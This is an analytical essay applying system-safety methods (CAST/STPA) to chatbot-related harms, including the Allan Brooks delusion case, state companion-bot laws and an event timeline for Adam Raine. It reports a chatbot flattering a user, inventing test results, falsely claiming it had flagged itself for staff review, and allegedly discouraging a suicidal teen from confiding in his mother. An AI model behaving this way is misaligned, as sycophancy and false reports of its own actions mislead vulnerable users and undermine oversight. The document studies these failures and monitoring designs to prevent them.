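Leveson's analysis of the May 2000 water contamination in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, shows what the upper levels of a control structure add. *E. coli* got into the town's drinking water, and seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Two brothers who ran the water system had not used enough chlorine and had falsified records. The provincial government's representatives blamed the local utility alone, but Leveson starts with the brothers and works up through the local health department and two ministries to the provincial government.

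Many of the flaws she finds are cases of missing feedback. Ontario closed its public water-testing laboratories in 1996 without requiring private ones to report bad results to the authorities. The laboratory that Walkerton hired in May 2000 regarded its results as confidential and sent them only to the utility. Local health officials assumed there was no problem because they hadn't heard of one.

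A chatbot provider is in a similar position to that laboratory. It has the evidence and a good reason to keep it private, while the people who could help, like Sewell's parents and therapist, may not know about the conversations. But a private conversation deserves far more protection than a water sample.

App stores act through age ratings and can remove an app, but they depend partly on what the developer tells them. Regulators set rules and bring cases, and they need feedback to know whether anyone is following the rules. California legislation enacted in September 2026 should provide some of that feedback because it requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children and submit to an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

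Courts are the last part of the control structure to act. A settlement like the one that ended Garcia's case may push a company to change its product, but other companies and parents learn little from it about what went wrong. ABC News also reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, and those cases may produce more evidence.

Each of these parties can also assume that another is dealing with the problem. In 1998 an inspection found serious faults in Walkerton's water system. The local health inspector read the report and filed it, assuming the environment ministry would follow it up, but the ministry did not make sure that the town fixed the faults. Similarly, an app store, a provider and a parent could each assume that one of the others had checked whether an app was suitable for a child.

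Pressure can also come from below. Walkerton residents complained about the taste of chlorine and urged the utility to use less. Chatbot users apply similar pressure when they give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

When the user is an adult, this structure has few people, and possibly nobody, between the provider and the user. An adult has no parent with authority over the account, may not have a doctor, and may have stopped seeing the friends who would have noticed a change.

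### Safeguards and what sets them off

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which keep up something like a relationship with the user. Some of the laws cover almost any conversational program. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws of New York, California and Hawaii as already in effect and the other nine as starting in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer users who express them to crisis services.

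California's SB 243 dates from October 2025. For users known to be minors, it adds periodic reminders to take a break (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). AI Law Wiki's *California SB 1119 AB 2023 Child Safety Chatbot 2026* (2026) gives the interval as three hours.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It commemorates Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law will set time limits for minors and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators that fail to act could be liable. AI Law Wiki's summary of the bill, written before it passed, also lists tools that let parents set time limits or turn off access.

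New York went further on 28 October, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. From 1 January 2027, a companion chatbot may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The state attorney general can sue, and a court could shut the chatbot down.

| Safeguard | Status in early December 2026 | What sets it off |
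|---|---|---|
| Referral to a crisis service | In force in New York, California and Hawaii | An event: the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Break reminders for minors | In force in California | Elapsed time |
| Alert to parents | Signed in California | An event: the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm |
| Time limits for minors | Signed in California | Elapsed time |
| Extra steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, from 2027 | A repeated or severe event |
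| Ban on flattery and implied relationships with minors | New York, from January 2027 | Neither: it covers every reply |

The crisis referral would have applied to the conversation in which Sewell described his suicidal thoughts. It might well have missed his last conversation, which depended on a private meaning of "come home". Alerts to parents have the same weakness, but they have the great advantage of reaching someone who can see the child.

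A reminder based on elapsed time works even when the chatbot's process model is wrong, because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. It comes close to what Leveson describes as a passive control, such as a fence, which keeps people safe simply by being there. But its effect depends heavily on how the provider counts the time. If the clock restarts with every session, a teenager who chats for two hours a night for ten months will spend about 600 hours with the chatbot and never see a three-hour reminder. A daily limit would do more against accumulation, though a teenager could get around it by opening a second account.

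Oregon's rule comes closest to responding to a trajectory. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the provider must offer "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. The rule covers a user's history, but only of suicidal statements. None of the safeguards in the table responds to the changes clinicians worry about, such as writing later each night or mentioning other people less each week.

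By limiting flattery, New York's ban would weaken the feedback in Ghosh and colleagues' model without anyone having to work out which users are in trouble. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, notes that the ban also restricts the use of things a child confided earlier, which could stop memory from carrying a delusion or a romance into the next conversation. Depending on how regulators apply it, the same restriction might make it harder for a chatbot to use a warning sign from the day before.

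The provider has to tell warmth from flattery in every reply, which is difficult. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined and that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends".

Most of these protections are for minors, except for the crisis referral and the notice that the user is talking to an AI. Many of the known delusion cases involve adults, and the laws do little about the part of the harm that built up gradually. New York's ban may still cover some adults, since Brinsa reads it as requiring providers to give every user the child's version until they establish that the user is an adult.

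### How hazard analysts have drawn AI systems

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same control structures and four types of unsafe control action as CAST, but analysts apply it before an accident. Several teams have tried it on AI systems, and their diagrams show that analysts have rarely had to model conversation so far.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed three systems and drew three control diagrams for each. The first warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, the second adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third turns written prompts into images for artists making storyboards. The person's position in the control structure differs between them. The artist is a controller whose prompts are control actions. The doctor's position depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore the alert, it is feedback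 to them, but if they must act on it, the system constrains their decisions. In the insulin system, the algorithm is the controller and sets the patient's dose.

The insulin system looks most like a chatbot that controls its user, but the chatbot has no equivalent of the device that measures blood sugar, the safe range that doctors agree on, or the pump that delivers a known dose. Nobody has a sensor for how firmly a person holds a delusion, or an agreed range for how attached a teenager may become to a fictional character.

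Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, draw one general control structure, with human controllers, such as an AI company's staff, above a process that contains an AI. In their worked example, an intelligence agency's AI agents monitor chats for bomb threats, so the AI observes the people chatting but does not talk with them. They leave out AI systems that act as controllers, human controllers who use AI to help them decide, management and regulators, and systems with no single controller. A user and a chatbot in a delusional spiral arguably form a system of this last kind.

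One of their loss scenarios does fit a user well, although they wrote it about organisations. In it, controllers know that they should switch a system off but are unwilling to because they have come to depend on it. Their account also covers gradual failure, in which a control system weakens as people grow complacent or their process models go out of date, until "some triggering event" exposes the weakness. They recommend regular audits to find such weaknesses early. That advice also applies to chatbots, but the gradual failure they describe ends with a trigger, which the cases here may not have.

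Neither study models a long conversation in which each side's messages change the other's. A limitation of STPA that Rismani and colleagues describe may partly explain why. They say it treats every interaction as control or feedback, which limits how well it can capture collaborative decisions and social influence. Most of the interaction between a user and a companion chatbot is social influence.

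### Does this deny the user's agency?

Someone might object to treating a person as a process. People choose to talk to chatbots, often for good reasons, and a diagram that puts them where a chemical tank would go seems to treat those choices as a malfunction.

Part of the answer is that a controlled process in STAMP can have a will of its own. For example, air traffic controllers control pilots, who control aircraft, but a pilot still has agency even though a controller can tell them to descend.

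The alternative of making the user the controller seems respectful because it credits them with agency, but it also makes them the operator, and investigators have long tended to blame operators. At Walkerton, the police arrested the two brothers three years after the accident, when the province had still not carried out most of the inquiry's recommendations. If an analysis makes Sewell the controller of a tool, the obvious finding is that he misused it.

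The objection is stronger as a warning about what providers might do. A company that sees its users as something to keep within limits has a reason to monitor them, infer their moods and interrupt them, and it will sometimes be wrong. An adult may lose access to a conversation that was helping. A teenager may stop confiding in anyone after a false alarm reaches a parent, and some teenagers have good reason to fear their parents. Pilots know the rules and have agreed to follow instructions, whereas most users have agreed only to terms of service.

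An analyst can address much of this by writing the constraints for the provider and not for the user. "The product must not keep endorsing a belief that is isolating the user from other people" restricts only the company, leaving users free to believe what they like and to talk for as long as they want. No one should enforce a constraint such as "The user must not hold a delusion." Restricting only the provider is harder with a time limit, which restricts the user directly and is easier to defend for a fourteen-year-old than for an adult.

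## Locating unsafe control actions when no single reply is unsafe

An analyst who has written a constraint such as "the product must not keep endorsing a belief that is isolating the user" still has to find the actions that broke it. Whether an action is unsafe depends on its context. For machinery, the context is often a current state that can be described in a few words, such as "during takeoff". In a long conversation, the context is how the conversation has developed, so a reply that is harmless on the first evening can be dangerous two weeks later, even with the same wording.

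### Writing the trajectory into the action

Leveson and Thomas build every unsafe control action from five parts. In their example, an aircraft's automatic braking system (the source) provides (the type) a brake command (the action) during a normal takeoff (the context), which slows the plane when it is already going too fast to stop safely (the hazard). They remark that engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context. Braking is dangerous only in some contexts, and the same is true of agreeing with someone.

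They allow the context to include previous actions, so their format has room for a trajectory. A first attempt might read:

*The chatbot affirms a belief when the user's conviction has risen over many turns, which can lead the user to act on a delusion.*

The handbook warns against two mistakes. One is to state the result instead of the context. For example, "The chatbot affirms a belief and causes a delusion" doesn't help a designer because it doesn't identify the circumstances in which the chatbot should have replied differently. The other is to give the controller's belief as the context. The context has to be the true state, and a wrong belief belongs later in the analysis, among the causes.

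The true state is hard to use here because no instrument measures conviction. To make the sentence usable, someone has to decide which belief it refers to, how to measure conviction at two or more points, and how many turns count as "many". The sentence also has to exclude ordinary learning. A student who spends a month studying evolution with a chatbot will become more convinced of it over many turns, and nothing has gone wrong. The danger is a rise in conviction without any new evidence from outside the conversation.

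Leveson and Thomas leave a similar blank in their aircraft example, where the brakes come on too late if they start more than "TBD seconds" (to be determined) after touchdown. Engineers can calculate that number from the plane's speed and the length of the runway, but there is no equivalent calculation for conviction yet.

### Allan Brooks and the theory of changing numbers

Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing that he had made a mathematical discovery. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives the fullest account. The *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), which Brooks's lawyers wrote for a suit against OpenAI, adds dated extracts from the transcript, but its commentary on them is one-sided.

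On 6 May, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. He had used the chatbot for years to help with recipes and work emails and, after his marriage ended, to talk through his feelings. He had no diagnosed mental illness. When he remarked that mathematics seemed like a 2D approach to a 4D world, ChatGPT called the idea "incredibly insightful". After 36 messages, it told him he had "pierced the veil". When he asked early on whether he sounded crazy or delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He sent screenshots to four old friends, who were also enthusiastic.

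Within two days he was obsessed. His theory was that numbers change over time, and ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics". He called the chatbot Lawrence. It gave him computer code he couldn't read and told him the results were promising. On 8 May he bought a paid plan on its advice. Soon it was telling him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. Shortly before three in the morning on 13 May, he asked whether it was stuck in a role-play that existed only inside their conversation. It answered that it was not, and that he had cracked 1024-bit keys.

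On 15 May, he sent warnings prepared by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other institutions. Almost nobody answered. Two days later, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable", and he started checking the street for a black van. When he wrote that he had lost his mind and needed human help, ChatGPT complimented him. By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, eating little and neglecting his job. On 19 May, he told ChatGPT that his brother thought he had some kind of mania. It replied that he was neither manic nor delusional, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

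He also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini answered that he would be an almost unprecedented genius if the theory worked. On 24 May he presented it as a hypothetical instead, and Gemini put the chance that it was real near zero. For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's answers into the other. ChatGPT eventually conceded that none of it was true and apologised.

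According to the complaint, there were more than 50 requests for a reality check and over 300 hours of use in 21 days, or 19 days by Milton's dates. Either period works out to more than 14 hours a day, so the total may include time when the chat was open but not in use.

### Adler's analysis and OpenAI's response

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years, obtained the full transcript from Brooks. It was more than a million words long. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, reports that Adler analysed parts of it with classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI and MIT had published in March 2025 to study users' emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

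These percentages have no baseline for comparison. Many ordinary requests leave little to disagree with, so a chatbot helping someone plan a holiday might also score high on agreement, though probably not on telling the traveller how unique they are. A single sample also can't establish whether ChatGPT became more agreeable between 6 May and 24 May or was that agreeable from the first evening. The quotations from that evening suggest that much of the agreeableness was there at the start.

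The classifiers existed two months before Brooks asked about pi, and that may matter more than the exact percentages. Adler told Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*) that OpenAI had tools capable of detecting the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running the tools on users' conversations at all. In either case, OpenAI had a way to detect the problem but nothing that acted on its output.

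Feedback from the user did not work either. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people would review the conversation. Adler knew that ChatGPT had never been able to do this, but the messages were so insistent that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the function, and it had not. These replies created a separate danger, because a user who thinks staff are already reviewing his case has less reason to contact them.

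Brooks contacted OpenAI. Adler found that its support team replied mostly with generic messages, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to trust and safety staff. Milton quotes a more candid email, in which a support worker wrote of "a critical failure in the safeguards".

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, by directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards and encouraging breaks in long sessions. The statement did not mention the classifiers. After Brooks sued, the company called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*.

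### What a controller could have observed

The transcript makes it possible to improve on the condition "when the user's conviction has risen". Conviction is a poor measure of Brooks's state. He asked more than 50 times whether the theory was real, so he clearly had doubts, and a program looking for steadily rising certainty might have missed him. But he steadily risked more on the theory. He bought a subscription on the third day, wrote to security agencies on the tenth, and by the end had used up a week of vacation and alarmed his family.

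Much of this was in the text that ChatGPT received. He told it that he was obsessed from the moment he woke until he fell asleep, and it called this obsession "in its purest and most sacred form". The reply of 19 May that told him he was not delusional also mentioned that he had been barely sleeping. A better version of the unsafe control action would therefore be:

*ChatGPT affirms the theory when the user has repeatedly asked whether he is deluded, reports losing sleep, and has had no confirmation from anyone outside the conversation.*

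Every part of that context appears in the log, so an analyst could check it, and a program could check it during the conversation.

The 50 requests also help to separate bad luck from a systematic cause. If ChatGPT had only a 10% chance of answering each request honestly, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be about 0.5%. According to the complaint, it reassured him every time. If so, something was pushing the answers in the same direction throughout, whether it was the accumulated text, the model's training or the way he asked. Gemini's first answer suggests that the accumulated text may not be the only cause, because Gemini had none of the history and still flattered him in response to a leading question.

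To detect such a context, a controller needs some record of the past. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a small feasibility study, uses a separate language model to judge each user message and each reply given the whole preceding dialogue. This is the right kind of observation, but it takes a lot of computation. Over 2,000 turns, rereading the whole dialogue at each turn means processing individual turns about two million times, and a million-word transcript may not fit in the model's context window.

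A running tally takes much less work. Factories use one, called a cumulative sum chart, to catch a machine that is slowly going out of adjustment. In an invented example, the tally rises by 0.4 whenever a classifier marks a reply as unwavering agreement, falls by 0.6 whenever it doesn't, and never goes below zero. If 40% of replies in an ordinary conversation get the mark, the tally falls by 0.2 per reply on average and stays near zero. At the 85% in Adler's sample, it rises by 0.25 per reply on average and would reach an alarm level of 10 after about 40 replies.

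For Brooks, the alarm would probably have come in the first day or two, when he was curious and enjoying himself. What the provider did next would determine whether the alarm was early or wrong.

Morrin and co-authors recommend measuring the person as well as the text, including shifts in certainty, openness to counterevidence and the urge to continue. A chatbot could ask about some of these directly, with questions colleagues ordinarily ask each other, such as "What would persuade you that this is wrong?" If the user can't answer, that is evidence about their openness to counterevidence that counting compliments would not provide.

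### Unsafe control actions at five levels

The table below applies the four types of unsafe control action to Brooks's case. It treats the provider as the controller, acting sometimes through the chatbot and sometimes through its staff.

| Level | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | Omits that nobody has checked the code-breaking claim | Tells him he is not delusional when he has barely slept | Announces that encryption is broken before anyone tests it | Rarely applies, since a reply is over at once |
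| Whole conversation | Suggests no break when he describes his obsession | Urges him to warn agencies on the strength of its own earlier claims | Concedes that the theory is false more than two weeks after he first asks | Keeps praising the theory for almost three weeks |
| Memory between sessions | Does not bring his earlier doubts into a new session | Brings in his feeling of being destined for greatness | Brings in a warning sign only after the crisis | Keeps treating the theory as sound after he has rejected it |
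| Product design | Gives the chatbot no way to pass a report to staff | Invites him to continue at the end of reply after reply | Lifts the free plan's limits as his use is climbing | Lets one persona run day and night without a limit |
| Company decisions | Connects its classifiers to nothing that acts | Releases an update that makes ChatGPT more sycophantic | Introduces a new test of long conversations five months after his spiral | Ends safety testing too soon, as the complaint alleges |

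Some entries have more evidence than others. The entries for replies and the conversation are based largely on dated messages. In the memory row, Milton reports only that Brooks told the chatbot he had always felt destined for something greater, and that it remembered. The rest of that row lists faults an analyst should look for, because a transcript alone does not show which stored details the chatbot used in a given reply. These faults are plausible because OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, and researchers at Penn State and MIT found that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with that user.

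At the company level, OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it withdrew the update before Brooks's spiral began. His lawyers argue that the withdrawal was not enough. They also allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release the model sooner, an allegation that has to be proved with internal documents rather than a chat log.

Leveson and Thomas don't require every type of unsafe control action to apply at every level, and an unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard might have caught it. Gemini eventually helped Brooks, but that doesn't excuse the replies he had to check.

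### Why timing and duration fit drift

The table's columns on timing and duration are useful because they measure against time, which the log records exactly, whereas an analyst has to infer the user's state. The table could have used a single column, since an analyst can turn almost any fault into "provides an unsafe action" by making the context long enough, as in "praises the theory when it has already praised it for two weeks".

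At the start, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. "Not even remotely crazy" was a fair reply to a man with an odd idea about pi. On 19 May, when he had barely slept and was expecting a government van, he raised much the same worry through his brother and received much the same answer. As a single reply, the answer may have been acceptable at first but was clearly unsafe later. Seen as one action that lasted from 6 May to 24 May, the reassurance was applied too long.

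Leveson and Thomas reserve the duration type of unsafe control action for continuous actions, such as holding the brakes on, so it does not directly fit a chatbot's separate replies. But they also show that an engineer can describe the same braking system as two commands, "start braking" and "stop braking". Releasing the brakes too soon then becomes a "stop" command given too early, and the analysis covers the same faults. An analyst can likewise treat ChatGPT's support for the theory as something that starts and should stop.

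The braking system has a "stop" command, but as far as the record shows, ChatGPT's design had no equivalent command to stop supporting a theory, so the command couldn't come even late. Jared Moore similarly said in an interview with Stanford HAI that these systems have no means of slowing a spiralling conversation.

Duration alone would be a crude test. A rule against affirming a claim for more than a set number of days would flag a chatbot that spends three weeks helping a novelist write a paranoid character or a mathematician work on a theorem. Limiting the rule to claims that nobody outside the conversation has checked would exclude most mathematicians. The novelist would be excluded if the rule also required that the user believe the claim, but that brings back the problem of knowing what someone believes.

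The types of unsafe control action also match the three ways harm builds up. A single reply that is bad by chance fits the type in which an unsafe action is provided. Drift is mostly support that goes on too long or a correction that comes too late. Accumulation, such as lost sleep, fits the duration type too, but the action applied too long is access to the product rather than any particular kind of reply.

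### The replies or the missing limit

One of two reasonable accounts of Brooks's case places the main unsafe action with the people who set limits on individual replies but none on how a conversation develops. On this account, most of the replies broke no limit. Compliments and help with writing an email are not dangerous, and a reviewer who drew twenty of the early messages at random would have approved nearly all of them. Adler's findings support this account, since a classifier that marks agreement is useful only to a company that has decided how much agreement is too much.

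The opposing account is that many replies were plainly wrong, and that focusing on the trajectory of a conversation excuses them. ChatGPT told a man with no training that he had cracked 1024-bit keys. It reported successful tests that never happened, told him that he was probably under surveillance, and claimed to have alerted staff when it couldn't. All of these statements would have been false and dangerous even in the first message of a new conversation, so they could be forbidden without a theory of how conversations drift.

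The second account is stronger for Brooks than it would be for many other users, because he kept asking for proof and ChatGPT gave him false test results. If ChatGPT had admitted that it had not run any tests, its praise would have had much less to rest on, and he might never have written to the security agencies. ChatGPT could have avoided inventing test results without knowing that the theory was worthless. Recognizing the theory's flaws also didn't require hindsight, since another company's chatbot dismissed it in minutes when he asked a neutral question.

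The company may still be responsible even if the replies were unsafe. ChatGPT's replies are products of training and testing, so an unsafe reply is evidence about the decisions made there. A technician can replace a chemical plant valve that sticks once, but if it sticks more than 50 times in three weeks, investigators would ask why nobody at the plant noticed. The two accounts differ mainly in their remedies. People who blame the replies will want stricter rules on what a chatbot may assert, while people who blame the missing limit will want a monitor that follows the whole conversation.

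Stricter rules should come first because they are simpler and don't require access to anyone's state of mind. They would not be enough in a case like Sewell Setzer's, where the last reply, "please do", made no claim. The monitor is for those conversations and for the first days of Brooks's, before the false claims began.

### Intervening too early

A monitor's intervention is also a control action, and it can come at the wrong time, go on too long, or make things worse. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe a user who felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automatic safety warning interrupted the conversation and left the user distressed and isolated. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Therapists regard ending treatment without a transition as abandonment, and Ni and Yang argue that a sudden scripted refusal can feel like abandonment to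 someone who has confided in a chatbot, often when they most need support. It may also discourage them from seeking help again.

The paper is a viewpoint, not a study. It relies on user reports and analogies with counselling, so it can't establish how often this happens or how badly it hurts people. But the mechanism is believable, and a very large number of people could be exposed to it.

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to an article from Santa Clara University. That is about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users the company has reported. A monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so only 6% of its alarms would be right. If it required flags on two separate days, and its errors on those days were unrelated, 85% would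 be right. Real errors would not be unrelated, because a novelist writing a paranoid character would set it off every day.

How sure a provider needs to be before intervening depends on the intervention. Let C be the harm of intervening when nothing is wrong and H the harm of leaving a spiral alone, and assume that intervening works. Intervening is then worthwhile when the probability that the user is in a spiral exceeds C/(C + H). If a mild remark to someone who didn't need it does a thousandth of the harm of a missed spiral, the threshold is 0.1%. If cutting off the conversation does a tenth of that harm, the threshold is 9%. A single flag from the invented monitor, which puts the probability of a spiral at 6%, would justify the remark but not the cutoff. The ratios are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that drastic measures need much stronger evidence than gentle ones, which can come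 early.

Waiting an extra day for better evidence mattered little in a spiral that lasted nearly three weeks, but it might be fatal for someone who is suicidal. A first expression of suicidal thoughts should therefore be enough to prompt intervention, even without evidence of a trajectory, which existing laws on crisis referrals don't require.

Ni and Yang propose a staged alternative to abrupt refusal. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis, slows the conversation when it detects risk, acknowledges the user's feelings, says in plain language which rule applies, and offers a choice of next steps, such as drafting a message to a trusted person or planning a call to a helpline. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

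One part of it, acknowledging feelings, would need care with someone like Brooks. Acknowledging a feeling is close to endorsing the belief that produced it, and a chatbot that is already too agreeable may not keep the two apart. ChatGPT's reply about his brother would have passed a test of warmth alone because it began with sympathy ("That hurts, Allan"), but it went on to explain why the brother was mistaken.

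There is some evidence that chatbots can do better. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude slowed a simulated user's delusion, while Grok and Gemini encouraged it. However, a simulated user can't feel abandoned, so the test doesn't show whether a real person would have kept listening.

In Brooks's case, the easiest opportunity to intervene came early, when he first asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT could have told him that he sounded curious, that the idea was probably wrong, and that a mathematics teacher could check it in an afternoon. It didn't need to diagnose him or end the conversation.

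## What an event sequence can record when harm is gradual

CAST requires a proximal event sequence even when no event explains the loss. At least one analyst has had to write such a sequence for deaths that followed a long decline. Braden Brower's MIT master's thesis, *Destructive Behaviors in Naval Shipyards* (2025), applies CAST to the suicides of three sailors assigned to the aircraft carrier USS George Washington. Brower serves in the US Navy, and Leveson supervised the thesis.

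### Three deaths during an overhaul

The ship had been in a yard at Newport News, Virginia, for years, undergoing the refuelling and overhaul that carriers get halfway through their working lives. The sailors died on 9, 10 and 15 April 2022. The Navy first investigated the proximate causes of the deaths and any link between them. A wider investigation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Investigation into Command Climate and Sailor Quality of Life* (2023), then covered problems common to carriers in long overhauls. Brower used only public Navy reports.

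The thesis has six event tables. Three follow one sailor each, and others follow the ship's living conditions and its support programmes. Every row has a date, an event and, usually, a list of questions that the event raises. The Citichem list consists almost entirely of things that happened at a particular moment, but many of Brower's rows do not:

- From 2018 to 2020, the second sailor had 34 mental health consultations.
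- From June 2021 to April 2022, the crew living aboard frequently lost basic services.
- In 2010 a study recommended replacing the building that housed crews ashore, and the Navy did not begin the work.
- By 13 April 2022, the third sailor, who worked nights and lived on a noisy ship, had built up about 130 hours of sleep debt.

A row can therefore span years, hold a count or a running total, or record an action that nobody took. But a row that covers years doesn't show how events were spread over that time. Thirty-four consultations in two and a half years average a little over one a month, which could be ordinary treatment. If twenty of them had come in the last two months, they would suggest a crisis, but the row would look the same.

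The sleep debt is the closest thing in the tables to a measure of accumulated harm. The Navy's investigators estimated that the sailor fell short by 13 hours of sleep a week and multiplied that by ten weeks. This assumes that the sailor never made up any of the lost sleep. If the sailor had made up a third of the outstanding debt each week, it would have levelled off at about 39 hours. The evidence is more direct for the last days, when the sailor slept for at most 14 hours out of 78.

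Long lists of this kind also need checking. In one row, the third sailor misses a required meeting in November 2021, but in another, the same sailor joins the ship two months later. One of the dates is probably wrong, which matters because the correct order of events is one of the few things an event sequence should provide.

### The flaws Brower found

Brower traces the hazardous conditions to four groups of flaws, at levels that run from the sailors' immediate supervisors up to Congress.

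The Navy gave the overhaul too little money and too few people. The contract was worth $4.7 billion, and the repairs needed $322 million more. Planning and oversight did not protect the crew when the schedule slipped. Inspectors had planned three days to check the living quarters but apparently finished in one. They tested the hot water by running it over their hands, and sailors had already started moving in. Feedback did not reach the people who made decisions. Senior leaders told investigators that they had not known about the living conditions, and no one recorded the second sailor's suicide attempt in the system that should have triggered more care. Leaders also assumed that the yard was more bearable, sailors more resilient and standard procedures more adequate than they were.

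None of these flaws could be dated to a particular day, and all of them affected every sailor on the ship. Leveson intends CAST to find flaws like these. One of Brower's safety constraints, "Sailors must not engage in destructive behavior", is less successful because it puts the duty on the person in danger, much like a rule that a chatbot user must not hold a delusion. Most of the other constraints apply to the Navy, such as the one requiring it to fund housing away from the industrial site.

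Brower added a system dynamics model, built mainly from stocks and flows, to show how the flaws affected one another over time. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, such as the number of trained sailors on a ship. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as the number of sailors who leave each month. A stock that affects its own flows forms a loop. The loop is reinforcing if a shortage of sailors makes the work harder and more of them leave, and balancing if the shortage leads the Navy to send replacements.

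The model's main finding is a capability trap, in which people under pressure put off things that maintain their capacity, such as training and rest, and so have less capacity when the next demand arrives. The model is qualitative and shows the direction of each influence, but it has no measured rates. It can explain why a ship's staff shortage might keep growing, but it can't be used to calculate how fast, or whether one more inspection would have changed anything. It covers the ship's staffing but not any sailor's state of mind, and strain on individuals appears only in the event tables.

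### Four kinds of row

An event sequence for a chatbot case needs rows like Brower's, and an analyst should mark what kind each row is, because different kinds support different conclusions.

1. *Dated event.* Something happened at a known time, such as a message, a purchase or the release of a new model.
2. *Interval with a measured rate.* Something went on between two dates, at a rate that someone counted, such as hours of use per day. A single interval can't show change, so an analyst needs at least two.
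3. *Threshold crossed.* A quantity passed a limit. The row has to include what the limit was, who set it and when.
4. *Intervention that was possible but not made.* A particular party could have acted and did not. The row has to include what that party knew at the time and what means it had.

The conditions on the fourth kind keep the list finite. Without them, it could include endless things that people did not do before a death, most of which no one had the chance to do. The conditions also protect people who did not know. A parent who had no idea that a child was confiding in a chatbot did not miss a chance to intervene, and the sequence should not list them as having done so.

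Brower's separate tables make it hard to compare a sailor's decline with what the ship was doing that month. For a chatbot case, a single table is better, with columns for the user, the chatbot, the company and the family, so that each row shows what all four were doing in the same period.

### A sequence for Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from Orange County, California, died on 11 April 2025. That August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains unusually many dates and counts for a case of gradual harm. The entries below come from this original complaint, not the family's later *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. They are all allegations, and the family's lawyers chose the quotations behind them.

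| Period | Adam | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | | Event: releases GPT-4o on 13 May, after cutting months of planned safety tests to a week | |
| September to October 2024 | Event: starts using ChatGPT regularly, for homework | Rate not given: answers questions on school, universities and driving rules | Event: has memory switched on by default | |
| Late autumn 2024 | Event: writes that he is lonely and feels no happiness | Missed: explains emotional numbness without suggesting a professional | | Event: he has recently lost his grandmother and his dog |
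| December 2024 | Threshold: mentions suicide, as a thought that calms him | Missed: replies that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts | Rate: 2 to 3 flagged messages a week | |
| January to February 2025 | | Rate not given: discusses methods, sometimes adding crisis resources | Missed: no flag ends a conversation or alerts a parent | |
| March 2025 | Rate: 3.7 hours a day. Threshold: reports a first attempt on 22 March and two more by 27 March | Missed: on 27 March, advises him against confiding in his mother | Missed: still no flag leads to action | Event: on 24 March, by his account, his mother does not remark on an injury |
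| 1 to 11 April 2025 | Event: reports a fourth attempt on 4 April and dies on 11 April | Missed: on 10 April, offers to help him write a farewell letter | Rate: more than 20 flagged messages a week | Event: his mother finds him |
| August 2025 | | | Event: on 7 August, publishes a test of GPT-4o in longer conversations | Event: his parents sue on 26 August |

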